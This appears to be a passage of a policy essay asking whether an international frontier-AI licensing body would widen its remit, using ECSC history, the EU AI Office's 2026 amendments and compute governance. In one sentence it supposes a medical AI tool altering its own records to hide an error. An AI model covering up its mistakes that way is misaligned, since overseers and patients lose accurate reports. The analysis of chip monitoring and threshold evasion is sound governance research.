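### Did the linkages lead to the Economic Community?

Haas thought that by 1958 the ECSC was already producing political integration. He pointed to growing trade in coal and steel between the six member states, and to companies and unions that had begun to organise across borders. He also believed many of these companies and unions had come to see European institutions as a way to get what they wanted.

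The two main international union federations had opened liaison offices in Luxembourg by October 1952. The common market had not yet opened, so they were acting on what they expected from the High Authority, not on any benefit it had brought them. Steelmakers also organised across borders, but this did not necessarily mean they supported a more competitive common market. One of the first things they did together was agree on minimum prices for exports outside the Community, and the High Authority said in June 1953 that it could not yet act against this cartel.

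The growth in trade is harder to interpret, because European industry was expanding anyway. Diebold found little evidence that the ECSC itself had changed the pattern of trade or production by 1958. Gillingham, writing about thirty years later, also thought that its economic effect was slight and that national governments had kept control of economic policy, even in heavy industry.

Alter and Steinberg call the ECSC "mainly a paper tiger". They found that governments regularly ignored its rules and kept their national markets separate. France went on controlling domestic steel prices, and Germany helped its steel firms with special tax credits and easy loans. Italy kept some of its exemptions beyond the agreed five years. The treaty required firms to sell at the prices they published, but many did not. In 1954 the High Authority admitted this and allowed them to deviate by up to 2.5%, but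 the Court struck the concession down. Diebold thought the episode showed that the High Authority could not enforce its rules, while Haas thought it showed flexibility.

Alter and Steinberg may underrate the common market's early effect. They call its opening for coal, iron ore and scrap in February 1953 largely symbolic, because there were hardly any tariffs or quotas to remove. Steel was more protected. France prohibited nearly all steel imports until 1 May 1953, and the six governments did lift their formal barriers, although Italy kept temporary duties. The ECSC was better at removing visible barriers than at stopping the subsidies and price controls that replaced or outlasted them.

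Part of the explanation is that the problems the ECSC was created to solve faded quickly. Steel was not critically scarce, and German industry was in no position to dominate Europe. The worst distortions came from exchange rates, national regulation and cheap government loans, which were mostly beyond the High Authority's reach. Functional spillover should be strongest when the sources of a problem lie outside a body's powers, as they did here. But Alter and Steinberg argue that governments did not much want a competitive steel market, so they had little reason to hand over other powers to get one.

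The institutions founded in 1958 do not suggest that governments had been won over to strong common bodies either. The EEC covered far more subjects than the ECSC but had weaker means of making governments comply. The High Authority could, with the Council's approval, withhold payments from a state that broke the rules. The EEC's Commission could only ask the court to declare that the state had failed in its obligations. Alter argues that this was deliberate, since governments had stronger options and chose none. Scope grew while the level of authority fell, which Haas's theory would not predict.

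The EEC also did not come about through a steady spread from one industry to the next. According to Alter and Steinberg, governments refused proposals for separate transport and atomic energy communities before they chose a general market, although they created Euratom alongside it. The governments based the negotiations on a report, published in translation by the High Authority as *The Brussels Report* (1956), that started from removing customs duties between the members. That would have been the obvious starting point for a general market whether or not coal and steel had come first.

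The best evidence for Haas is frustration with the ECSC. By the summer of 1953, according to the German trade-union monthly, more and more people doubted that integrating single sectors was the best approach, and the tax dispute had damaged the Community's reputation in Germany. In October the Mouvement européen (1953), a group campaigning for European unity, presented a report on what a common market was and how to achieve one. Both documents date from well before the governments' decision, which is necessary for a fair test.

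But they do not show what governments thought. The tax dispute that convinced a trade-union writer of the need for common taxes led the German parliament to raise a levy instead. Campaigners for a united Europe had also wanted more than coal and steel from the beginning. The ECSC's difficulties probably strengthened the argument for a general market, but the evidence is too thin to say that they caused it.

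### What the ECSC passed on

The six member states used the ECSC treaty as a model text when they negotiated the general common market. They kept its basic arrangement of four institutions but usually reduced the common institutions' powers. This influence on the ECSC's successors had little to do with freight rates or taxes.

They also copied the *preliminary ruling*, a procedure that lets a national court ask the European court how to interpret a European rule before deciding a case. Alter and Steinberg consider this transfer extremely important for the EU's later development. The procedure had been a fairly minor part of the ECSC treaty, and the EEC did not need it to make the coal market work.

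The third legacy was reassurance about Germany. Gillingham has a low opinion of the ECSC's economic record, but he credits the Schuman Plan with ending the contest for control of heavy industry that had wrecked earlier attempts to reorganise Europe. The plan also helped France and West Germany become partners. Without that partnership, France would have found it much harder to open its whole economy to German competition.

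Alter and Steinberg suggest that the High Authority's weakness also made further integration easier to accept. Governments had seen that the Council could control it and that it would overlook their breaches of the rules. If this is right, governments agreed to a wider common market partly because the first one had taken less power from them than they had feared.

### Which linkages pass the four questions

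The first of the four questions, whether governments cared about the original goal, has the same answer for every linkage. Governments cared a great deal about secure supplies and German power, but those worries eased during the 1950s. They cared much less about fair competition between steelworks, the goal that freight rates and taxes obstructed. The answers to the other three questions differ by field.

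| Linkage | Did the goal depend heavily on it? | Did governments find the case for action compelling? | Was extending the ECSC the best answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight rates | Yes | Yes for open discrimination, less so for the rest | Not needed for open discrimination, which the treaty already covered |
| Turnover taxes | Yes, if mills were to compete fairly | Yes, but France and Germany wanted opposite remedies | No, because a common tax had to cover other goods too |
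| Wages and movement of workers | Only in part | No | No |
| Competing fuels | Yes, for coal | Not enough to agree on a common response | No, and atomic energy went to Euratom |

None of the four linkages passes the test. Freight rates come closest, but the governments were applying the treaty they had signed, so the High Authority's scope did not grow. Turnover taxes produced the most pressure but failed on the last question, because a government could not sensibly change its whole tax system for the sake of steel, or let coal and steel officials redesign it.

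The frontier-AI body could face the same difficulty. If privacy law stopped its inspectors from seeing how people used a licensed model, its members might agree that the law had to change. But privacy law also covers hospitals, banks and shops, so governments would be unlikely to hand it to an agency that supervises a few large AI developers. They would be more likely to write an exception for the inspectors or act through a body with a general remit. On the first question, the AI body might do better than the ECSC, because its members could care more about preventing catastrophes than the six cared about competition in steel.

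The ECSC's legacy was mostly imitation and precedent. Governments imitate an existing institution because copying saves them work or because they like the design. A precedent makes a later step seem safer, as the ECSC did for cooperation with Germany. Neither imitation nor precedent requires a problem in the original field that only wider powers can solve. If states later founded a biotechnology agency and copied its statute from the frontier-AI body, the AI body would have been influential, but its own remit would be no wider.

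## General-purpose reach across sectors, and the case of the EU AI Office

Frontier AI has more uses than coal or steel ever had, which suggests a simple argument for expecting the remit of a body that governs it to widen. General-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and go into many products, enter every sector of the economy. A body that decides which models developers may train therefore affects every sector and, on this argument, will eventually make rules for those sectors as well.

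The first two steps are roughly right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Functional spillover depends on what the body needs from other fields to do its own job, and the argument shows only how those fields rely on the body.

### How far general-purpose models reach

In *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg describe a general-purpose technology as one that spreads to many sectors, keeps improving, and helps the industries that use it to invent things of their own. The electric motor is an example. Once motors were small and cheap, factory owners could put one on each machine instead of driving a whole floor from a single steam engine, and they rearranged their factories to suit. The new factories gave motor makers a reason to build better motors.

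AI models fit this definition fairly well. The same model can draft a contract, write software and summarise a patient's notes, without its developer having to train a new one for each job. The EU's 2024 AI Act gives a rough idea of the range. It treats certain uses as "high-risk" in eight areas, including education, hiring, policing, border control and the courts. It also covers AI in products that have their own safety laws. An amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has codes for AI in eleven groups of such products, among them toys, lifts and medical devices. Cars, trains, ships and aircraft come under a further set of laws. These lists show where lawmakers thought AI could do harm, not how much each sector uses it, but few other technologies would need lists this long.

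The second step of the argument holds too. If the frontier-AI body requires a developer to block detailed questions about viruses, some vaccine researchers would lose a useful tool, and the body would affect medical research without having any authority over it.

### Reach and dependence

Hospitals need electricity, but power grid regulators don't supervise surgery. They don't need to, because they can keep the supply steady however well or badly the surgeons work.

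The ECSC's history fits this. In 1952 coal heated homes, drove trains and generated electricity, and steel went into much of what factories made, but the High Authority never took charge of the industries that bought coal and steel. Its troubles came from matters that affected the market it was trying to create, such as freight rates.

A body's purpose partly determines how much it depends on the sectors it reaches. The Frontier AI Collaborative, which Ho and colleagues described in 2023, would spread access to AI. A model is of little use to a clinic without a reliable internet connection, digital patient records and staff who know how to work with it, so the Collaborative would soon need action on telecommunications, health administration and training. This is consistent with Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory, in which the gains from a general-purpose technology depend on what its users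 change about their own work. A body that exists to prevent catastrophes depends much less on these sectors, because it can fulfil its purpose even if clinics never adopt a model, though patients may be worse off.

AI's reach across sectors could still matter through politics. Hospitals and banks could gain or lose from the body's decisions, so they might start taking their problems to it, as Haas expected companies and unions to do with the High Authority. But most would probably want faster licences or looser conditions. They would be pressing the body to use its existing authority differently, which gives nobody a reason to put it in charge of hospitals. A sector facing conflicting national rules on AI might be an exception, if it saw the body as a way to get a single set.

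### A diagnosis tool and a cyberattack

Suppose a company uses a licensed frontier model to build a tool that reads medical scans, and hospitals in forty countries buy it. Months later, doctors discover that it misses one kind of tumour and that patients have died as a result. Medical regulators can order the company to correct the tool or take it off the market, as they would with a faulty scanner. The frontier-AI body can ignore the matter, because the tool's quality doesn't affect the body's ability to prevent mass harm.

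The same model could be used in tools at thousands of hospitals, so one fault might appear in all of them at once. If the fault was lethal and doctors were slow to notice, the deaths could add up to a catastrophe. That would give the body a reason to test models more thoroughly before licensing them, but not to regulate hospitals, because the fault would be in a model it already licenses.

The first signs of a dangerous model might also appear in hospitals, for instance if the tool altered its own records to cover up an error. The body would want to know about this, but it could get that information without gaining authority over medicine. EU law already has an arrangement of this kind. Under *Article 75* of the AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, national authorities that cannot finish an investigation because they lack information about the underlying model can ask the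 EU's AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

A cyberattack is a harder case. Suppose a licensed model is good at finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them, and a group uses it to shut down power grids in several countries in winter. Harm on that scale would fall within the body's remit. The body can require safeguards in the model, or require the developer to check customers' identity and purpose before giving them access. But users may find ways around the safeguards, or somebody may steal the model. In time, a model below the compute threshold may be capable of the same attack.

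The remaining defence is then to fix the software. Its makers have to repair the flaws and electricity companies have to install the repairs, and the body has no authority over either. If the controls on the model stop nearly every attacker, the body can leave cybersecurity to others. But if they only hold attackers back for six months, the body mainly gives defenders time to prepare, which helps only if they use it.

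The body could partly address this within its existing remit by licensing a model on condition that the developer first gives it to the makers of widely used software, so that they can find and fix flaws in their products before anyone else finds them. This would help with companies that want to fix their products, but it would do little for a water company that runs fifteen-year-old control software and can't afford to replace it.

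So preventing catastrophes probably does depend on cybersecurity, but governments would not necessarily put the frontier-AI body in charge of it. Many already have cybersecurity agencies, some with close ties to the intelligence services, and would be very reluctant to give an international body a list of unrepaired flaws in their power grids. Even the EU, whose members trust each other more than most, has a separate law on the security of digital products, the Cyber Resilience Act. Under rules that the European Parliament and Council restated in 2026, a high-risk AI system that meets that law's security requirements also counts as meeting those of the AI Act, as far as the two overlap. The lawmakers linked the two sets of rules but kept both. In Schmitter's terms, the cyberattack is more likely to lead to spill-around than to widening.

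Medicine may well use AI more than cybersecurity agencies do, but it puts much less pressure on the international body to widen its remit. Asking what would prevent each possible catastrophe is a better way to predict where that pressure will come from than counting the sectors that use AI.

### The AI Office and its original remit

The EU AI Office is the closest thing to a working example of a body that started with general-purpose models and was then given more tasks. It is part of the European Commission and has no treaty of its own. The AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the Office carries out that enforcement.

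The Act distinguishes a model, which is what training produces, from a *system*, which is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. National market surveillance authorities, the agencies that check whether goods on sale obey safety law, supervise most systems, so the Office's field was narrow. Its purpose was still wider than that of the proposed frontier-AI body, because the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights and isn't limited to preventing catastrophes.

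The line between models and systems was never entirely clear. The 2024 text, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, has the Office monitor and supervise a system if the same company developed both the system and its underlying model. For that purpose, the Office had all the powers of a national authority. The article did not specify that these powers were exclusive, which left some doubt about who would act first if a large developer's chatbot broke the rules.

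The original Act also expected national authorities to need the Office's help. A recital, one of the numbered paragraphs in which EU lawmakers explain their reasons, let them ask the Office for assistance when they could not obtain information about a model (text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). This made the Office important to them, but it didn't mean that the Office was unable to do its own work.

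### What changed in 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act. The European Parliament approved the final version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted the package on 29 June. It was published on 24 July, according to the law firm blog Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later. The new version of Article 75 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

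| | 2024 text of Article 75(1) | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Systems a developer builds on its own general-purpose model | The AI Office may monitor and supervise them | Only the AI Office supervises them, with exceptions |
| Systems built by another company in the developer's corporate group | Not mentioned | Treated like the developer's own |
| AI in very large online platforms and search engines | Not mentioned | Only the AI Office supervises it |
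| Systems an unrelated company builds on the developer's model | Not mentioned, so national authorities supervise them | National authorities still supervise them, unless they form part of a very large platform or search engine |

A "very large" platform has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission already supervised these platforms under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on matters such as illegal content. The new text does not require the AI in such a platform to use a general-purpose model, so a program that only chooses which videos to show next could fall under the AI Office, which was set up to watch general-purpose models.

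The amendment also made the Office's powers much more specific. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal offices during an inspection. If the company resists, national authorities must help and can bring the police. The Office can fine companies that break the rules, and can charge a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. These powers resemble the High Authority's powers over steelworks.

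Most of this is build-up for a developer's own products, because the Office could already supervise them and now has clearer and stronger authority to do so. It counts as widening for AI in large platforms, which is a new subject for the Office. The EU's common rules already covered both kinds of system, so the change was in who enforces them.

The Office has had little chance to use its new powers. The same amendment postponed most obligations for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for the eight areas of use and to August 2028 for AI in products. Until then, the Office can enforce little more than the Act's bans and transparency rules against the systems newly under its authority.

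### Why lawmakers moved these systems

The European Commission presented the transfer as one of several ways to make the Act simpler to apply. It argued that the same officials should handle a platform's duties under both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, so that the two would not clash. It called its amendments "technical in nature" and did not prepare an impact assessment, on the grounds that they only helped carry out rules that politicians had already agreed.

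The European Parliament and Council of the EU gave a similar explanation in the final text. They wanted more coherent, clearer and more effective supervision, and they noted that the Commission was already in sole charge of the models. They also cited "the reach and impacts of AI systems" connected with that power. But reach only explains why supervising these systems matters, and a capable national authority might have supervised them just as well.

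A stronger argument for putting these products under the AI Office is that some safeguards are outside the model. In a recital on sexual images, the amendment lists measures that can stop an AI system from producing them. Developers apply some during training, by cleaning the data or teaching the model to refuse certain requests. Others are part of the product built around the model, such as filters that check each answer and tools that detect abusive customers. Officials who could examine only the model would miss the safeguards in the product. The amendment doesn't use this point to justify the transfer, but it is the best argument that the Office's original task depended on overseeing the products as well.

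The frontier-AI body would run into the same problem. A filter in the developer's chatbot may be what prevents a licensed model from helping someone make a virus. If the body can inspect the training run but not the chatbot, it cannot tell whether the filter works. It would have a good reason to extend its inspections to the developer's own products, and perhaps to those of other companies that offer the model to the public. This is probably the strongest functional pressure that general-purpose models would create, and it has little to do with whether the people using those products work in a hospital or a bank.

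### Where they stopped

The European Parliament and Council of the EU excluded several kinds of system from the Office's new authority, even if the same company made both the system and the model:

- AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.
- AI that helps to run critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supplies.
- Certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.
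- AI for use in the courts.

The Commission itself had proposed the exception for products. According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, the exceptions for infrastructure, police, borders, finance and the courts came from the Council's draft, as did a rule on inspections. Under the final law, the Office must ask a judge for permission to inspect a company wherever national law requires it, but the judge may only check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive. Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that Parliament's draft also limited the Office's authority, in somewhat different ways.

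The Office has no authority over the hospital tool, whoever builds it. If a medical company builds it on another company's model, national authorities supervise it because the two companies are unrelated. If the model's developer builds it, national authorities still supervise it because it is a medical device. In both cases the Office supervises the underlying model, as the frontier-AI body would.

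Governments also kept control of critical infrastructure, along with policing and border control. Critical infrastructure is the more surprising exception, because a failure in a country's electricity supply could cause mass harm, and common authority might be expected to cover the greatest dangers. The AI Office is not a catastrophe agency, so its case doesn't directly test what the frontier-AI body's members would do. But it suggests that governments may be most protective of the fields most closely tied to catastrophic risk.

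Other provisions seem designed to stop the Office from extending its reach. The Office may not use a more general power to avoid conditions the regulation sets on a specific one. It may use information from its investigations only to enforce the AI Act. If officials learn something about a platform under the Digital Services Act, they need the company's agreement to use it under the AI Act, and the same applies in reverse. The Office must also notify the national authority concerned before it bans a system from that country's market. When a national authority asks it to look into a suspected breach, the Office has four months to explain whether it will act.

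These rules make cultivated spillover harder, because an official who finds a privacy problem while inspecting a chatbot cannot use the evidence to argue that the office should handle privacy too. Drafters of a treaty for a frontier-AI body could copy most of these limits if they wanted to keep its remit narrow.

### Machinery and a new ban

The amendment reduced the AI Act's direct role in industrial machinery. Machines had come under both the Act and the EU's machinery regulation, which made extra work for manufacturers. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's statement on the vote, machinery is now exempt from the direct application of the Act. Instead, the Commission will write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For medical devices, toys and other products, the Commission may now switch off particular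 requirements of the Act where the sector's own law protects people equally well.

The argument from reach does not account for this. When a general-purpose technology enters an established sector, it usually finds a regulator already there, with its own experts and habits. Two regulators for one machine cost more than one, so companies and officials have a reason to push the newcomer out. Wide reach can therefore create pressure to narrow a body's remit. Here, the change moved AI in machinery from a general AI law to a sectoral one. It wasn't spill-back for the EU as a whole, because machinery still has common rules on AI.

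The amendment also widened the Act for reasons that had little to do with functional need. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing them. The ban was not in the Commission's proposal, but lawmakers added it to protect victims because "nudification" apps had spread. The Act's other tasks could still be carried out without it. Because the Act was already open for amendment, lawmakers had a chance to address a serious but unrelated concern. The same might happen if members of a frontier-AI body reopened its treaty to adjust a threshold.

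### The Commission's earlier gains in digital policy

The 2026 amendment built on powers that the Commission had gained a few years earlier. Heidebrecht (2025), in *Digital Policy as a Driver of Integration*, asks whether neofunctionalism can explain those gains. The study distinguishes breadth (the range of subjects the Commission deals with, or scope) from depth (its power to decide, or level of authority). It compares the money for digital projects in the EU's pandemic recovery fund with the pair of 2022 laws on digital services and digital markets.

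Heidebrecht worked from legislative documents, position papers from governments and six interviews in Brussels in 2022 and 2023. Three of the people interviewed advised members of the European Parliament or its staff, one worked for a European political party, one was a former member of the Parliament and one was an analyst at the Commission. The study looks for four conditions that should make spillover more likely:

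- Problems cross borders, and separate national rules make them harder to solve.
- The Commission already has a role in the field.
- Governments see a threat from outside.
- The public pays little attention or approves of EU action.

All four were present in the regulation of online platforms. Germany and France had passed their own laws on harmful content, but found that national rules did not work well against companies operating everywhere, so they began to ask for European ones. The EU's data protection law had left enforcement to national authorities, where it ran into bottlenecks. The two 2022 laws gave the Commission direct authority over the largest platforms, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover under one and 10% under the other. Ireland, where several of the companies have their European headquarters, was sceptical about parts of the package.

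Spillover explains the recovery fund less well. At least a fifth of its roughly €670 billion had to go to digital projects, which gave the Commission influence over national plans. But the Commission had no established role in this kind of spending, and there was no obvious problem of conflicting national rules for governments to solve. The fund came out of hard bargaining. Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden wanted more loans and stricter conditions, and the deadlock broke when Germany backed a French plan for grants. Heidebrecht concludes that agreement among governments mattered more here, although the Commission helped by presenting digital investment as part of the recovery.

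The difference between the two cases is more useful than the positive result in the first. Heidebrecht chose platform regulation partly because neofunctionalism ought to work there. A failure would have counted heavily against the theory, but a success counts for less. None of the six interviews was with a national official, so the claim that governments changed their minds rests on what they published and what people in Brussels remembered. This is thin evidence for the step on which neofunctionalists and their critics disagree.

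The study does not cover the AI Office, but it helps to explain the platform part of the 2026 amendment. The Commission could argue that it should supervise AI in large platforms because it had been supervising the platforms since the 2022 law. Each power made the next look like a minor adjustment. A new frontier-AI body would have no existing powers to build on in this way.

### Other explanations for the Office's growth

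The AI Office may have gained authority for reasons unrelated to spillover. The official reason is simplification. European leaders called for less red tape in 2024, and the Commission responded with ten packages of amendments on subjects from farming to defence. The AI amendment was part of this campaign. The Commission estimated, in answers made available by the Council of the EU, that central supervision would need 53 extra posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff, and that leaving the work to the member states would take 117 posts in total. This estimate deserves some caution because the Commission stood to gain authority from the change, but one team of specialists could plausibly cost less than 27 national ones.

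A week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were also behind schedule in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. If a law cannot work because national agencies don't exist yet, lawmakers have a practical reason to give some of the work to an existing office. That is a kind of functional pressure, but it comes from weak administration and would disappear once the member states caught up.

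Companies wanted a single supervisor as well. HackerNoon's *EU's AI Omnibus Pivoting From Regulation to Active Deployment* reports that they had long complained that authorities in different countries interpreted the rules differently. This is fairly weak evidence of what companies wanted, and it doesn't show that their complaints changed the law. The European consumer organisation BEUC also supported a stronger AI Office in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provided it had safeguards and enough resources, and warned that "one bottleneck should not replace another".

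We can test these explanations against which supervision moved to the AI Office and which stayed with national authorities. If lawmakers had mainly wanted to save money, they could have centralised much more, since 27 authorities duplicate each other's work on banking software as much as on chatbots. If they had mainly wanted to please industry, they would also have given a single supervisor to the many companies that build products on someone else's model. Dependence between models and products explains the changes better, because the Office gained supervision of products from the companies whose models it already supervised. It cannot explain why the Office also gained supervision of AI in large platforms that uses no general-purpose model, but that change fits the Commission's existing role under the Digital Services Act.

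None of these accounts explains the exceptions without also referring to the powers governments wanted to keep. Policing, borders, courts and power supplies are close to the core of what states do, and the Council protected them, as intergovernmentalists would expect. Intergovernmentalists could also point out that the 2024 text had already given the Office a share in supervising developers' own systems, and that, according to Mondaq, all the institutions agreed on centralising that part. Governments seem to have accepted only what they were already willing to accept two years earlier. Most plausibly, functional links helped determine where the Office's authority grew, within limits set by governments' interests.

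### What the case can tell a global body

The AI Office grew inside a political system that took seventy years to build. The Commission could propose the amendment on its own initiative, and a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of governments could pass it without national ratification. The process took about eight months. A member of Parliament who voted against the amendment could not exempt their country from it. But a government with doubts about widening a frontier-AI body's remit could refuse to ratify the change, as any of the six member states could have done with an amendment to the ECSC treaty.

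The Office also relies on institutions that a global body would not have. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the Office's fines, which makes it safer for governments and companies to accept them. National police have to help its inspectors. The Commission provides the Office's budget and many of its staff, so the Office did not have to persuade anyone to trust a new organisation.

The AI Act's breadth may be an even bigger difference. Before the amendment, the member states had already agreed on common rules for AI in schools, workplaces, courts and many products. The amendment mostly changed who would enforce them. The members of a frontier-AI body would have agreed only on catastrophic risk, so they would have to settle what the new rules should be before widening its remit. The Office's growth is very little evidence of whether they could reach such an agreement.

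The exceptions are more informative, because EU members share a court, a parliament and a large body of law, and still would not let a common office supervise AI in their power grids, police forces or banks. Governments with much less in common are unlikely to allow more. They might let a frontier-AI body inspect the chatbots of the companies it licenses, because that is close to its original task. They seem much less likely to give it authority over the sectors that use AI.

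This comparison is weakest for cyberattacks. The EU could keep some fields away from the AI Office because other common laws already covered them, as the Cyber Resilience Act does for the security of digital products. No worldwide law sets security requirements for software. If the frontier-AI body's members became convinced that they could not prevent a catastrophe without such requirements, they would have to create a separate regime, extend the body or accept the risk.

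## Chips as a point of control

The frontier-AI body would license training runs above a compute threshold, so it would depend more directly on AI chips than on any sector that uses AI. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips, and very few companies can make them. Relying on chips could keep the body's remit narrow, because inspectors can monitor them without entering hospitals or banks. It could also draw the body into the chip trade and AI research, because a limit on training achieves little if developers can get round it.

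### From lithography machines to data centres

Several companies work on an AI chip before it reaches a data centre. A designer such as Nvidia sends its circuit design to a factory, almost always one owned by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. It then adds high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type that comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

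Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, treats TSMC, the memory makers and ASML as the main chokepoints in *What you need to know about AI chips*. A *chokepoint* is a stage of supply with so few producers that whoever controls it can restrict everyone downstream, as whoever controlled the Ruhr's coking coal could in 1947.

TSMC had a record 72.5% of the market for making other companies' chips in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares cover chips of every kind, including those in phones and cars. TSMC's share of the market for the most advanced AI chips is close to 100%.

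Design is less concentrated. At the end of 2025 Nvidia's chips provided over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, and Google's came second. Huawei, which American export controls have cut off from TSMC, uses a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for about 6% of the AI chips sold that year.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The gap between individual sites is even wider. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

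China's share is smaller when chips are counted by owner instead of location. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which may provide about a third of the compute in China.

### Why compute is easier to control than software

The first full statement of the case for governing AI through its chips came from Sastry and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that compute has four useful properties:

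- **Detectable.** Large training runs need big data centres that draw a lot of power. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading system in March 2025 had 200,000 chips and needed as much electricity as 250,000 households.
- **Excludable.** A government can stop a shipment of chips. It can do much less about data, algorithms or trained models, which people can copy.
- **Quantifiable.** Officials who know how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they ran can work out the most computation it could have done.
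- **Concentrated in supply.** A few companies dominate design, lithography and manufacturing, so a regulator has few places to watch.

Most of this still holds for new chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers it much easier to track chips as they leave the factory than to find chips already sold. Most AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, but a limit on training depends on how many chips are unaccounted for, not on their share of the total.

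Epoch AI's middle estimate is that the chips smuggled into China have computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s, within a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100 can do up to 990 trillion operations a second. If one developer gathered all 660,000 in one place and ran them at half speed, it could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under four days. The smuggled chips are presumably scattered among many buyers, but even a tenth of them could finish the same run in about five weeks.

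These properties also apply to training much more than to use. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. One of the best openly available models takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a dangerous model has leaked, controlling large data centres won't do much to contain it.

### How chips could keep the remit narrow

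A compute threshold gives the frontier-AI body a boundary that doesn't depend on what a model is for. Its inspectors would check how much computation a training run used, which would be the same whether the developer planned to sell the model to schools or to banks. The EU AI Office has had a less clear boundary between models and systems, which left room for argument about who supervised a developer's chatbot.

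The boundary would also make it harder for ambitious officials to take on new subjects. They could not justify rules on AI in hiring, for example, by claiming that a hiring program was a large training run. And because only a few companies can afford such runs, the body could do its work with a small staff of specialists, who would have little reason to learn about employment law.

A compute threshold cannot fully define the body's remit, because the body also has to decide what conditions to put in a licence, and some safeguards are in the product rather than the model. Its main weakness, though, is that it keeps the remit narrow only while dangerous models need more compute than the threshold allows. If they come to need less, the body has to change the threshold or find something else to control.

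### A draft treaty that starts with training

A draft treaty from November 2025 shows how much else that might be. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI that is much better than people at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that such an AI could cause human extinction. Barnett is one of the draft's four authors, so *The Closing Window* isn't an independent check on it.

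The draft begins by banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring the coalition's approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are strict enough that they would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Governments that distrust each other would want proof that everyone was obeying, and inspectors can't check what a chip is doing if they don't know where it is. So the draft requires members to find the AI chips they already have, using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility.

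New chips could still escape monitoring, so the coalition would track them from the factory. Countries outside the coalition could make their own chips, so members would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. The treaty would then extend to the semiconductor industry and foreign trade, although its purpose would still be to stop one kind of training run.

The last step, a ban on some research, is the most controversial. A limit on compute leaves developers free to make models more capable by using their compute better, so Scher and colleagues would ban some research on AI algorithms. They would also ban research that could defeat the monitoring. Officials would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, and medium-sized training runs could use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills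 for the banned research, which would make those people easier to monitor.

Scher and colleagues expect these rules to need adjusting. Under their proposal, the head of the coalition's technical body could immediately change the compute thresholds, the limit on unmonitored chips or the boundaries of banned research if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The ECSC's High Authority had no comparable power and needed the Council's unanimous consent to act in unforeseen situations.

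The draft puts every measure in the treaty from the start, so it does not show spillover. It is useful as a list of what a limit on training depends on, written by people who wanted the limit to work. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, which is a far more demanding goal than the frontier-AI body's. They also say that the political will for this does not exist. A body that licenses frontier models might not need some of these powers, depending on how quickly its threshold becomes outdated.

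### How quickly a threshold wears out

If a capability takes *C* operations to train today and better methods divide that number by *g* every year, it will take *C* ÷ *g*ᵗ operations after *t* years. If *C* is 10²⁶ and *g* is 3, it will take 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, after three years. A model with the same abilities would then fall far below a threshold still set at 10²⁶, and the body would miss it.

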